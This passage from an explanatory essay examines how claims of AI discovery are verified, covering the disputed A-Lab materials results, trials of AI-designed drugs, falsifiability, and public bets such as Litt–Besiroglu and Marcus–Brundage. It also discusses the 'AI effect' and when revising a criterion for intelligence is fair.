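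Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues reexamined the published X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. In the computer-predicted structures, each kind of metal atom had its own positions in the crystal, but in many real crystals different metals share positions at random. Palgrave and Schoop's team judged that about two-thirds of the compounds reported as new were probably known materials with this kind of disorder, which the automated analysis had misidentified as the predicted ones. Ceder accepted that a person could analyze the X-ray data better, but he defended the A-Lab as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do.

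As with the ten Erdős problems, most of the supposed discoveries were already known. This mistake was harder to detect because the chemists had to reinterpret measurements, which experts can disagree about, while Bloom only had to recognize the papers. The strongest test would be for another laboratory to make the compounds and study them with more precise methods.

On the same day as the A-Lab paper, Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME model had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which about 380,000 should be stable. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri of the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined a sample of the structures and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Predicting that a crystal would be stable is worthwhile, but it counts as a discovery only once someone has made the crystal.

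### Trials of AI-designed drugs

Medicine has the strictest procedure. In a randomized controlled trial, researchers randomly assign patients to receive either the drug or a placebo, and normally neither the patients nor their doctors know who got which. The researchers register the main outcome in advance, so they cannot pick a flattering one later.

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is one of the clearest cases of a drug that AI helped design from the beginning. Insilico used AI both to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to generate the molecule. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Zuojun Xu and colleagues reported the results of a 12-week trial with 71 patients in Nature Medicine in 2025. On average, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 milliliters more at the end of the trial than at the start, while those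 on placebo could breathe out 20.3 milliliters less.

The difference is encouraging in a disease that normally gets worse. But the trial's main purpose was to test safety, and only 18 patients took the highest dose. The 95 percent confidence interval for their improvement ran from about 11 to 186 milliliters and overlapped with the placebo group's. A larger and longer trial could confirm the benefit or find none.

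Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, has gone further. In December 2025 the drug company Takeda announced that the pill had beaten placebo in two large phase 3 trials, the last stage before a company applies for approval. In more than half of the patients who took it, psoriasis improved by at least 90 percent within 16 weeks. It is less clear whether AI designed the drug, because its developers combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and chemists chose which molecules to make.

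Even a successful trial shows only that the drug works, not that AI is good at designing drugs. Most drugs fail in trials however people find them, so a single success could easily be luck. Judging AI's ability requires counting all the AI-designed candidates that entered trials, including those that companies dropped, and comparing their success rate with the usual one.

### The checks side by side

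| Question | Mathematics | Laboratory science |
|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | Compile the formal proof, list its axioms and run several independent checkers | Predict unpublished results, repeat the experiment elsewhere or run a controlled trial |
| Does it answer the question? | Compare the formal statement with the original wording | Compare the reported outcome with the one registered in advance |
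| Is it new? | Search the literature and ask specialists | Search databases and rule out known materials or effects |
| How autonomous was the AI? | Publish the prompts and record who proposed the approach | Also record who chose the target, ran the experiments and interpreted the data |
| What did it cost? | Report computing, staff time and checking | Add equipment, materials and trials |
| What failed? | Report every problem tried and the number of attempts | Report every candidate tested, including those dropped |

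## How to state a skeptical claim so that it can be proved wrong

Even a verified result proves a skeptic wrong only if the skeptic had ruled it out. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing listed things that people thought no machine would ever do, including being kind, having a sense of humor, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience and doing "something really new." He wrote that people usually offered no support for these claims. He suspected that they were generalizing from the machines they had seen, most of which were ugly and served one narrow purpose.

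Some of these claims are much easier to test than others. A programmer can test whether a machine learns from experience by comparing its performance before and after practice, but nobody knows how to check whether it enjoys strawberries and cream. The claim that a machine cannot do anything really new is hard to disprove, because its defenders can always reply that a given result was not *really* new. Turing asked in return how anyone could be certain that their own original work had not simply grown out of what they had been taught.

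Turing's own forecast was more exact. He expected that in about fifty years, a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would imitate a person in a typed conversation so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Nobody reported a program that could do this by 2000. Because Turing gave a date, we can say that he was wrong about it.

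The physicist E. T. Jaynes recalled in *Probability Theory* (2003) a talk that the mathematician John von Neumann gave in Princeton in 1948. When someone in the audience objected that a mere machine could not really think, von Neumann answered that if people would "tell me precisely what it is that a machine cannot do," he could always make a machine that did it. Taken literally, this is false, because Turing proved in 1936 that no machine can work out, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running. A precise description of a task also does not explain how to do it. Riemann stated his hypothesis precisely in 1859, but the statement did not show mathematicians how to prove it. Still, von Neumann's demand is reasonable, since people who cannot say what a machine would have to do cannot later judge whether it has done it.

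### Falsifiability and severe testing

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it, a property he called falsifiability. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), he gave "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" as an example of a statement that no observation could contradict. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he remembers telling the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child, and cited his "thousandfold experience." Popper replied that Adler's experience had presumably now become thousand-and-one-fold. A skeptic who is ready to explain any AI success as retrieval or brute force is in much the same position as Adler.

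Popper also distinguished general claims from claims that something exists. One black swan disproves "all swans are white," but nobody can disprove "there is a white raven somewhere," because the search would never end. By this logic, "AI will never prove a famous conjecture" is a bold claim, since a single proof would refute it. "AI will one day cure cancer" can't be proved wrong, because there is always more time. With a deadline, either side can be proved wrong.

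In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a test it would probably have failed if it were false. One of her examples is weighing herself before and after a trip. If several good scales all show that she gained weight, and show no change in an object of constant weight, she has strong evidence of the gain, because the scales would be unlikely to all show one if she hadn't gained weight.

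A prediction that AI will not do something by a certain date can come true simply because nobody tries. Suppose AI can do the task, there is a 50 percent chance that anyone makes a serious attempt, and an attempt succeeds 80 percent of the time. The prediction still has a 60 percent chance of coming true (1 − 0.5 × 0.8), even though the skeptic is wrong about what AI can do. If three independent attempts are certain to be made, that chance drops to 0.2³, or less than 1 percent.

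### The parts of a usable claim

A skeptic who wants credit for being right has to settle seven things beforehand:

- The task, meaning what the AI has to produce.
- The conditions, such as which tools and data it may use and whether one success is enough.
- The human help it may receive. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, for example, a writer counts an article as the AI's own work even after colleagues have given it two rounds of comments.
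- The budget for computing and staff.
- The date.
- The judge.
- The probability that the claim will hold.

The claim "AI will never make a real discovery" has only one of these, a rough idea of the task. Someone who holds this view could make it testable in seven steps.

1. Choose a task. "Real discovery" might mean a theorem, a drug or a new concept. A skeptic who regards mathematics as a special case could choose biology and say that AI will never find an unknown cause of a human disease.
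2. Set the conditions. Nobody may have published the idea before, and two laboratories with no ties to the developer must confirm it.
3. Limit the help. People may supply the question and the data and run whatever experiments the AI requests, but the AI must propose the cause.
4. Set a budget of, say, $1 million for computing, not counting the laboratory work.
5. Replace "never" with the end of 2030.
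6. Name three biologists as judges and give them the complete logs.
7. Add a probability, such as 80 percent.

The claim is now: "There is an 80 percent chance that by the end of 2030, no AI system will have proposed a previously unpublished cause of a human disease that two independent laboratories have confirmed. The system must work on a computing budget of $1 million, and people may supply only the question, the data and the experiments." The judges apply the rules. To make the test severe, the skeptic could add that the claim lapses unless developers make at least 20 serious attempts.

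The first step is the hardest because it forces skeptics to decide what they meant. They may still believe "never," but only their prediction up to 2030 can be proved wrong within a reasonable time. If an AI does find such a cause, they can't object that finding causes isn't real discovery.

In mathematics, choosing the task can be as simple as fixing a list of problems. Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, a question on a play-money betting site, uses the open problems in a Wikipedia article as of August 1, 2025. A proof counts only if most mathematicians accept it and no person solved the problem first. The rules require "a valid proof found by an AI" but don't specify how much human guidance is acceptable, which is a serious omission after Alpöge's account of how he guided Claude to the Riemann proof.

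### Two bets

Two well-known bets include nearly all seven parts. One is between Daniel Litt, the Toronto mathematician, and Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) sets out the terms. The other is between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage) gives the terms in full.

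| | Litt and Besiroglu | Marcus and Brundage |
|---|---|---|
| Made | March 2025 | December 30, 2024 |
| Task | Number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 2025 | Eight of ten tasks, from following a film to making a Nobel-caliber discovery |
| Conditions | New research, normally repeatable | Not a separate system for every task, but some tailoring allowed |
| Human help | No detailed mathematical guidance | "Little or no" help with books, screenplays and discoveries |
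| Budget | $100,000 of computing per paper | About $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task |
| Deadline | March 2030 | End of 2027 |
| Judge | Litt | A panel chosen by agreement |
| Stakes | Litt's $750 against Besiroglu's $250 | Brundage's $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, all for charity |

Neither bet states a probability, and the odds only set a minimum for how likely each bettor should think he is to win. Someone who risks *a* dollars to win *b* breaks even if the chance of winning is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Litt therefore had reason to accept if he thought AI had at least a 75 percent chance of failing. Brundage needed to be at least 91 percent sure that AI would succeed, but Marcus needed only a 9 percent chance that it would fail. Marcus and Brundage later added a note asking readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. In early 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus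 question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 percent chance, so by their estimate Brundage had offered far too much.

Even these limits hold only if people bet solely to make money. Marcus and Brundage have both promised to donate their full stakes whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. A stated probability would have been more informative than the odds.

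### Litt's concession

Litt's bet grew out of a social media thread in which he mocked exaggerated predictions about AI. He thought models would probably do high-quality mathematical research within a couple of decades, and Besiroglu thought it would happen sooner. The bet depended on autonomy from the start. While they were working out the terms, Litt wrote that AI would quite likely be involved in an *Annals*-quality paper by 2030, but that it was "quite unlikely that it will be able to produce one on its own."

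In a February 2026 essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, Litt wrote that he now expected to lose. His factual views had changed only gradually, but he thought he had misjudged even the existing models. He thought this had shown more in the mood of his comments than in their content. Quanta Magazine quotes his conclusion after First Proof that AI is very likely "bigger than the computer." But he was still unsure how well models could find analogies or do the other informal work research depends on.

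He conceded in early August, more than three years before the deadline. The immediate reason was OpenAI's release on August 1 of ten results by an unreleased model. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI had chosen problems with no progress for at least a decade, and it said each solution cost less than $2,000, a fiftieth of the bet's budget for one paper. But OpenAI did not disclose how many attempts had failed. If only one in 50 had worked, each success would have cost about $100,000, including the failed attempts. A trader had asked on the Manifold page whether the budget had to cover failures, and another commenter thought it did.

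No AI had published a paper in the *Annals* when Litt conceded his bet. "It still has not happened, but I expect it will happen very soon," he said in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. His concession is therefore evidence of what a well-informed skeptic had come to expect, not proof that AI had met the terms. A month later, Litt (2026) wrote in *A beginning for mathematics* that AI systems were "autonomously resolving major open questions."

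Litt was the judge of his own bet, an obvious conflict of interest, so he said beforehand that he would lean toward Besiroglu if the outcome was unclear, and he kept his word. Strangers making a similar bet should not rely on that much goodwill.

Litt also learned that the bet had measured less than he intended. He had meant it as a proxy for whether AI had an "absolute advantage over top mathematicians in doing math research." He told Be Giant he had imagined that a model able to produce one *Annals* paper could produce any of them, which turned out to be "definitely not true." Models do excellent work in a small part of mathematics, where their strengths make up for abilities they lack. Litt was wrong about the claim he bet on, but he can still reasonably say the question behind it is open.

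### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

Marcus took the ten tasks from lists he had published in 2023 and 2024. He and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on progress in robotics. They agreed that eight successes would be "strong evidence" of general intelligence. The panel will rule after the deadline, so the positions in this table are estimates.

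| Task, in brief | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film and know when to laugh | Plausible, but hard to score |
| 2. Answer questions about the plot and characters of a new novel | Probably within reach |
| 3. Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without invented facts | Unclear, mainly because of the writing |
| 4. Learn almost any new video game within hours | Partly achieved |
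| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Plausible, but reliability is uncertain |
| 6. Reliably write bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines for a non-expert | Length within reach, reliability doubtful |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books | No accepted example |
| 8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | No accepted example |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | Disputed |
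| 10. Turn published proofs into a form a computer can check | Probably within reach |

The evidence on video games is mixed. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, reports that Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in June after about 50 hours of play. But FireRed is an old game, and the bet requires new ones. In Slay the Spire 2, a recent card game, AI agents won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher, even with software built specially for the game.

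Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time at some software tasks that take people years or decades, provided that the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. For 90 percent reliability, the tasks would have to be ones that take people only hours or days. The bet requires reliability, and a non-expert user may not be able to provide thorough checks.

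Marcus and Brundage amended the tenth task after Litt objected that "arbitrary" proofs may rely on theorems nobody has yet formalized. Under the revised terms, which Litt discussed with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, the AI must convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics without failing on any of them. Each paper may rely only on results that are already in formal libraries or can be traced back to them with a limited amount of reading. A system that converts 95 percent of such papers correctly would pass only 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰), and one that converts 99 percent would pass 82 percent of the time. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that AI can handle a very long published argument, but not that it can convert 20 papers without a failure.

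Brundage can lose at most two tasks and still win. If the panel finds no Pulitzer-caliber book and no Oscar-caliber screenplay, AI must succeed at all eight of the others. Even if AI had a 90 percent chance at each of those, it would have only a 43 percent chance of succeeding at all eight, assuming the tasks were independent. The real chance would be higher, because better models improve at several tasks at once.

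In that case the bet could depend on whether AI had made a "Nobel-caliber" discovery "with little or no human involvement." That wording is almost as vague as "real discovery," despite the care that went into the terms. The Riemann proof is important enough, but mathematics has no Nobel Prize, and Alpöge chose much of the direction. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents may have needed less guidance, but they relied heavily on earlier human work.

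The bet could also be a poor test of general intelligence if Brundage loses. A reader of the announcement pointed out that very few people can write a Pulitzer-caliber book or make a Nobel-caliber discovery. An AI could fail several of these tasks and still be more broadly capable than most people.

### What would change researchers' minds

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere about whether AI will automate AI research (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). When someone made a prediction, the interviewers often asked what evidence would change that person's mind. Milestones or evidence of this kind came up in 22 of the 25 interviews.

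Eight answers concerned programming. A professor wanted to see a model write 10,000 lines of entirely correct code, the same length that Marcus and Brundage use. Five answers concerned what Field and colleagues call existence proofs, such as an AI training a 7-billion-parameter language model almost unaided. A doctoral student would count it if an AI proposed a new idea for improving models after their initial training and showed that it worked at 30 billion parameters.

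Most of these answers specify a task but leave out the budget, the date and the judge. A researcher at a leading AI company came closer to a usable claim, with a prediction that anyone can check. The researcher chose tasks that take a person 40 hours, as measured by METR, and estimated that AI was about five doublings away from that level. At the assumed rate of one doubling every four months, AI would reach it after 20 months, in the spring of 2027.

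Nearly all the milestones in the paper would make rapid progress look more likely. They are a good guide to what would persuade a skeptic, but they reveal little about what would make an optimist doubt. The sample is also small and may be unusual, since only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part.

### One forecaster's predictions for 2026

Adding probabilities to a set of forecasts lets readers check the forecaster's uncertainty against the results. In January 2026, Cotra published forecasts in Planned Obsolescence for five kinds of task, each with an easier and a harder version. She gave AI an 80 percent chance of doing each easier version by the end of 2026 and a 20 percent chance of doing each harder one. If her probabilities are well calibrated, AI should do about four of the easier tasks and about one of the harder ones.

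By August 13, AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks. It had played Pokémon about as well as a typical ten-year-old and solved the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably also made a simple two-hour story game. Cotra was unsure whether any AI could yet organize a child's birthday party from start to finish. She had found no sufficiently coherent four-minute AI-made film, but expected one by December.

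Among the harder tasks, AI had clearly not planned a 100-guest wedding or matched a top player at Slay the Spire 2. It had also not made a ten-hour game or a short film to the standard Cotra had set. The fifth task was to write a paper "from scratch" that a leading mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference could publish. AI had done mathematics of that quality, but several people doubted that it could explain the work well enough to write the paper. Cotra decided that her forecast had been "beaten in spirit."

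A single outcome can't refute an 80 percent forecast, because it allows for failure one time in five. Popper recognized that probability statements are not strictly falsifiable. The usual solution is to score many forecasts together. The Brier score, for instance, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better. If AI completes four of Cotra's easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of the year, her score will be 0.16. Somebody who answered 50 percent to everything would score 0.25.

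Ten forecasts are still very few. If tasks like Cotra's easier ones each had a 60 percent chance of success, AI would complete at least four out of five about 34 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent if the chance was 80 percent. That result would be only modest evidence that her figure was right.

Her forecasts also show how wording can drift. In January she said only that the AI would get "some time" to learn Slay the Spire 2 and would have to match a top player. In August she described the standard as a top player with 50 hours of practice. The change probably made her meaning clearer, but it also made the task easier, so forecasters should save the original wording. She also judged the forecasts herself, though she left much of the work to Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave different answers about the birthday party.

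### What exact wording can miss

One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues objected that the more concrete a threshold for regulating AI is, "the more decoupled it becomes from the abstract intelligence explosion risk." The objection applies equally to skeptical claims. Cotra noticed a related bias in her own list. She had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are also disproportionately easy for AI.

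Litt's bet has this problem, and so does Manifold's market *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* The market's rules require publication in a prestigious journal, but Alpöge released his proof without a paper that a journal could print. Traders who correctly expected a proof could therefore lose to those who chose "no proof."

Questions on real-money prediction markets can also be too vague to settle clearly, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes. Traders on Polymarket bet more than $100 million on whether Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit. He then wore jackets that some news organizations called suits and others did not. Another site, Kalshi, had promised to settle a question about the size of the Oscars audience when a major news source published the figure. It used the first number in the *New York Times*, although the newspaper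 printed a higher, corrected one the next day.

Longer rules help, but nobody can foresee every case, so someone has to use judgment. Marcus and Brundage handled this well by stating their purpose alongside their criteria. They wanted to find out whether each task was technically feasible at a modest cost, and they didn't want AI to fail a task merely because no company had bothered with it. Judges who know the purpose can decide an unforeseen case without inventing a new standard. It is still better if the judges have no stake in the result.

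A vague claim avoids these problems only because it can't be proved wrong. When an exact claim fails, people still have to decide how many of their related beliefs to give up. As the philosopher Imre Lakatos stressed, scientists rarely abandon a whole theory after one failed prediction.

### Optimists under the same rule

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning a system that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given examples in an earlier essay, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels. AI has since proved unsolved theorems, but that does not make the whole forecast true.

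Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, makes Anthropic's forecast testable. The forecast will be clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI is obviously unable to do any of three things: carry out AI research with virtually no human help, do nearly all the remote work of a research laboratory in most fields, or do the great majority of office jobs that people can do remotely. It also estimates that, for the forecast to stay on course, AI would have to make Anthropic's research engineers about five times as productive by September 2026 and do virtually all of their engineering by December.

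Optimists can also choose a measure that is exact but unhelpful. Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code by about September 2025. Redwood Research judged that this had not happened, and noted that the result would have been hard to interpret if it had. AI was probably already writing most of Anthropic's code, yet employees estimated that it made them only 20 to 40 percent faster. Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026 reported that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code in September, a year after Amodei's date, so whether he was late or wrong depends on whose code he meant.

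Some optimists give both a date and a probability. Ren and his co-authors put a 60 percent chance on AI forecasting world events better than most trained people by the end of November 2026. They contrasted this with the view in the skeptical newsletter AI Snake Oil that it would take at least a decade. Besiroglu has also taken the skeptics' side. In an earlier bet, described in Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he and Matthew Barnett offered even odds that no more than one of several listed advances would occur by January 2026.

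Anthropic gave no probability for powerful AI, so Redwood Research assumed the company meant about 50 percent. Redwood's own estimate was 6 percent. If powerful AI does not arrive in time, the odds in favor of Redwood's view should not quite double, because Redwood gave that outcome a 94 percent chance and Anthropic's assumed chance was 50 percent. If it does arrive, the odds in favor of Anthropic's view should rise about eightfold.

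## When changing the criterion is fair and when it is not

People whose predictions about AI fail can concede, as Litt did, or decide that they had chosen the wrong test. Changing the test can be fair, even though it often looks like an excuse, because people sometimes learn what a test measures only by seeing what passes it. Skill at arithmetic once seemed a good sign of intelligence, and anyone who never revised that criterion would have to call a pocket calculator intelligent.

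### The AI effect

In *Machines Who Think*, her history of AI, Pamela McCorduck wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, "a chorus of critics" replied that this was not thinking. Wikipedia quotes the passage in its article on the *AI effect*, the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it.

The best-known summary comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler and is usually quoted as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet." In *CV*, a page on his website, Tesler writes that in about 1970 he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet."

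The misquotation describes only a change of label. Once a program reads handwriting reliably, people call it ordinary software, and AI researchers are left with the problems they haven't solved. Tesler's own sentence is about the concept of intelligence. He thought many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else. For people who reason this way, no achievement could count as evidence that a machine or an animal is intelligent.

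*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) cites Alan Turing's 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery," in which he wrote that when we can explain and predict a machine's behavior, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence." Sometimes the explanation is a good reason to be less impressed, because it shows that a program can do only one thing. But human abilities presumably have explanations too, so an explanation alone cannot rule out intelligence.

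The AI effect is a pattern in how people react, so it does not show whether a particular critic is wrong. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence," complained that as soon as something works, no one calls it AI anymore. Yet he too dismissed Deep Blue as brute force. He could consistently object to the habit and still think the critics were right about one chess computer.

### Experiments on what makes people human

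The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin ran experiments to test whether people who feel that AI threatens their uniqueness change their view of what it means to be human. Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, reports that they began to wonder about this after noticing that people discussing AlphaGo's victories tended to turn the conversation to what AI still couldn't do.

Researchers drew up a list of 20 human traits. AI shares ten of them, such as using logic, using language and recognizing faces. The other ten, such as holding beliefs, having a sense of humor and feeling love, seemed distinctively human. In a survey, 200 people rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, but only slightly more capable on the shared traits.

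In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential various traits are to being human. Those who read about AI rated distinctively human traits as more essential than those who read about trees did. The project had five studies with 5,111 participants in total. Later studies tested whether people had guessed what the researchers wanted, and found that a brief mention of AI's progress was enough to produce the effect.

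With about 400 people in each group, an experiment can usually detect a difference as small as a fifth of a standard deviation, so the effect could be reliable but small.

Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people would rate the shared traits as less essential after reading about AI, but participants only raised the importance of traits they assumed AI lacked. This weakens the study as proof that people move the goalposts, because nobody in it withdrew credit for logic or language. The participants were also judging what makes someone human, not what counts as intelligence, and they had not committed to a criterion beforehand.

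Santoro and Monin also collected their data in the months before ChatGPT became widely known, and they ask whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened. *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024) later found a somewhat different effect. People exposed to language models rated their own minds more highly but considered the same mental abilities less unique to humans. Both findings can be true, because people can value a trait more while doubting that only humans have it.

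### Critics who have not moved

People often use a criterion in place of a question they find hard to put into words. Suppose someone asks for a study showing that a dietary supplement works, then rejects one because the manufacturer paid for it and another because it had 12 participants and no control group. The person wanted to know all along whether the supplement works, and neither study is good evidence of that, even though each rejection looks like a new demand.

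A near miss can also reveal a criterion that people did not know they had. *Summits and Goalposts*, an essay by a university teacher, describes a class discussion about whether a chatbot can be a friend. One student had close friends they talked to only online and in writing, which a chatbot seemed able to offer too. The student then realized that these friends would expect to meet if one of them traveled nearby. Nobody had mentioned this condition before, because every earlier online friend had been a person and could satisfy it.

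Observers can also think that skeptics have changed their criteria when they are actually hearing from different skeptics. Suppose there are 100 skeptics, each with one fixed criterion, and each of ten milestones is the criterion for ten of them. Every time AI reaches a milestone, the ten skeptics who chose it concede. After nine milestones, the remaining ten still say that AI has not done what matters. Someone who listened only to the objections would have heard a new demand after every success, although no skeptic changed their criterion.

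We need a critic's own earlier statement to show that the critic moved the goalposts. Aaronson's recollections of his colleagues do not provide one.

### Lakatos and the polyhedra

Imre Lakatos studied how people respond when an example contradicts something they believe. His *Proofs and Refutations*, which began as a series of articles in the 1960s, is an imaginary classroom discussion about a formula of Leonhard Euler's. According to the formula, any solid with flat faces satisfies V − E + F = 2, where V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. The students soon find solids that give a different result.

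| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a smaller cubic cavity inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Two tetrahedra joined along an edge | 6 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Square picture frame with mitered corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |

One student rejects the hollow cube as a counterexample. He says a polyhedron is a surface, not a solid, so the hollow cube is two polyhedra. When another student produces the joined tetrahedra, the first student tightens the definition again. Lakatos calls this "monster-barring," which means excluding a counterexample by redefining a term. The formula still holds after each change, but nobody learns anything about other shapes.

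A better response is to find out why the proof fails for the counterexample. A standard proof removes one face and stretches the rest of the surface flat. This works for a cube but not for a picture frame, because of the hole through the middle. Mathematicians eventually found a more general formula, in which the result is 2 − 2h for a solid with h such holes. It gives 0 for the frame and −2 for a frame with two openings, which anyone can check by counting. This revision also preserves Euler's formula for ordinary solids, but it makes predictions about shapes outside the original argument.

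Lakatos later applied the same idea to science. When a prediction fails, scientists usually keep the theory's central claims, its "hard core," and change a surrounding assumption. He thought this was reasonable as long as the change predicts something new. He called a series of theories "progressive" if its changes keep making new predictions, and "degenerating" if they only explain away failures.

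*Summits and Goalposts* explains the difference with two examples from astronomy. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position. Astronomers who put the earth at the center of the universe are said to have kept adding epicycles, or circles upon circles, to fit planetary motions they had already observed. Historians think this story exaggerates how many circles they added, but it clearly illustrates a revision that predicts nothing new.

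Le Verrier tried the same method again when Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory either. In 1859 he proposed another unseen planet, which astronomers named Vulcan but never found. The proposal was wrong, but it was as fair as the first because observers knew where to look for the planet and could fail to find it.

The essay's example of a fair revision in AI is ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles that François Chollet started in 2019. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. The best models of the time scored about 5 percent on the first version, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 80 percent in late 2024. A harder version followed in early 2025, and leading models took about a year to approach human performance on it. In the third version, from March 2026, the system has to explore an unfamiliar environment and work out its own goals. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus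 4.7 both scored below half a percent.

The essay considers the series progressive because each version specifies beforehand what a system must do to succeed. Such a series might go on forever, but Chollet offers a reasonable end point: general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), however, argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that in practice ARC has become one more benchmark on which developers chase the top score.

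Lakatos's scheme may not fit the debate. Nguyen argues in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that ideas of intelligence are not the hard core of any single research program, because people keep revising them as new systems appear. This is a good reason not to ask whether the concept of intelligence is progressive or degenerating, but we can still ask this of one critic's claim about what AI can do.

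### Three questions about a revised criterion

Three questions help to separate a fair revision from a rescue:

1. Does the critic admit that AI met the old criterion?
2. Could people have identified the flaw in the old criterion before AI met it?
3. Could the critic's new claim turn out to be wrong?

The first and third questions matter most. Some flaws become visible only when a machine passes the test, so a critic who fails the second question may still be right. But flaws are easy to find in hindsight, so it helps to check whether the objection would also exclude things the critic accepts. For example, a critic who dismisses an AI's proof for using known methods should also be willing to dismiss most proofs by people.

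#### The Turing test

Turing's forecast about typed conversation came true about 25 years late. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, questioners chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine side by side, and took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time when it was told to play a particular character. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* notes that the achievement barely made the news.

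People who say the Turing test no longer matters are at least not denying that a machine passed it. A flaw in the test had also been public for decades. According to *Passed the Turing Test* (2024), John McCarthy and Claude Shannon called it a "strong criterion" in a 1956 preface. But they also pointed out there that a machine could in principle pass by looking up every reply in an enormous dictionary, which is not what anyone means by thinking. Ten years later the simple chatbot ELIZA persuaded some of its users that it understood them.

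Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, called the test "a joke, sort of" in 2013, and *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) quotes his view that Turing never meant it to decide whether a machine was really intelligent. Minsky made the 2013 remark more than a decade before GPT-4.5, so it was not an excuse for dismissing that model's result. Arthur C. Clarke took the test more seriously, writing in the novel *2001: A Space Odyssey* that a machine able to pass was thinking "by any sensible definition of the word." A reader who agreed with Clarke until 2025 and then lost interest in the test would need to explain why.

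Dropping the test is therefore fair in general, and the answer to the third question depends on what replaces it. Marcus's bet with Brundage lists tasks that AI might complete, so Marcus could lose. But no conversation with a machine could refute the objection that "it only imitates."

*The Trouble with the Turing Test*, in The New Atlantis, stresses that Turing's prediction depended on conversation, not on proving theorems or playing chess like a grandmaster. Anyone who still considers the test sufficient should have conceded in 2025 that machines can think, without waiting for one to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

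#### The unit distance result

People played down OpenAI's unit distance disproof in two main ways. Wood suggested that mathematicians would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent as much time looking for one. Others emphasized that the crucial ideas came from earlier human work.

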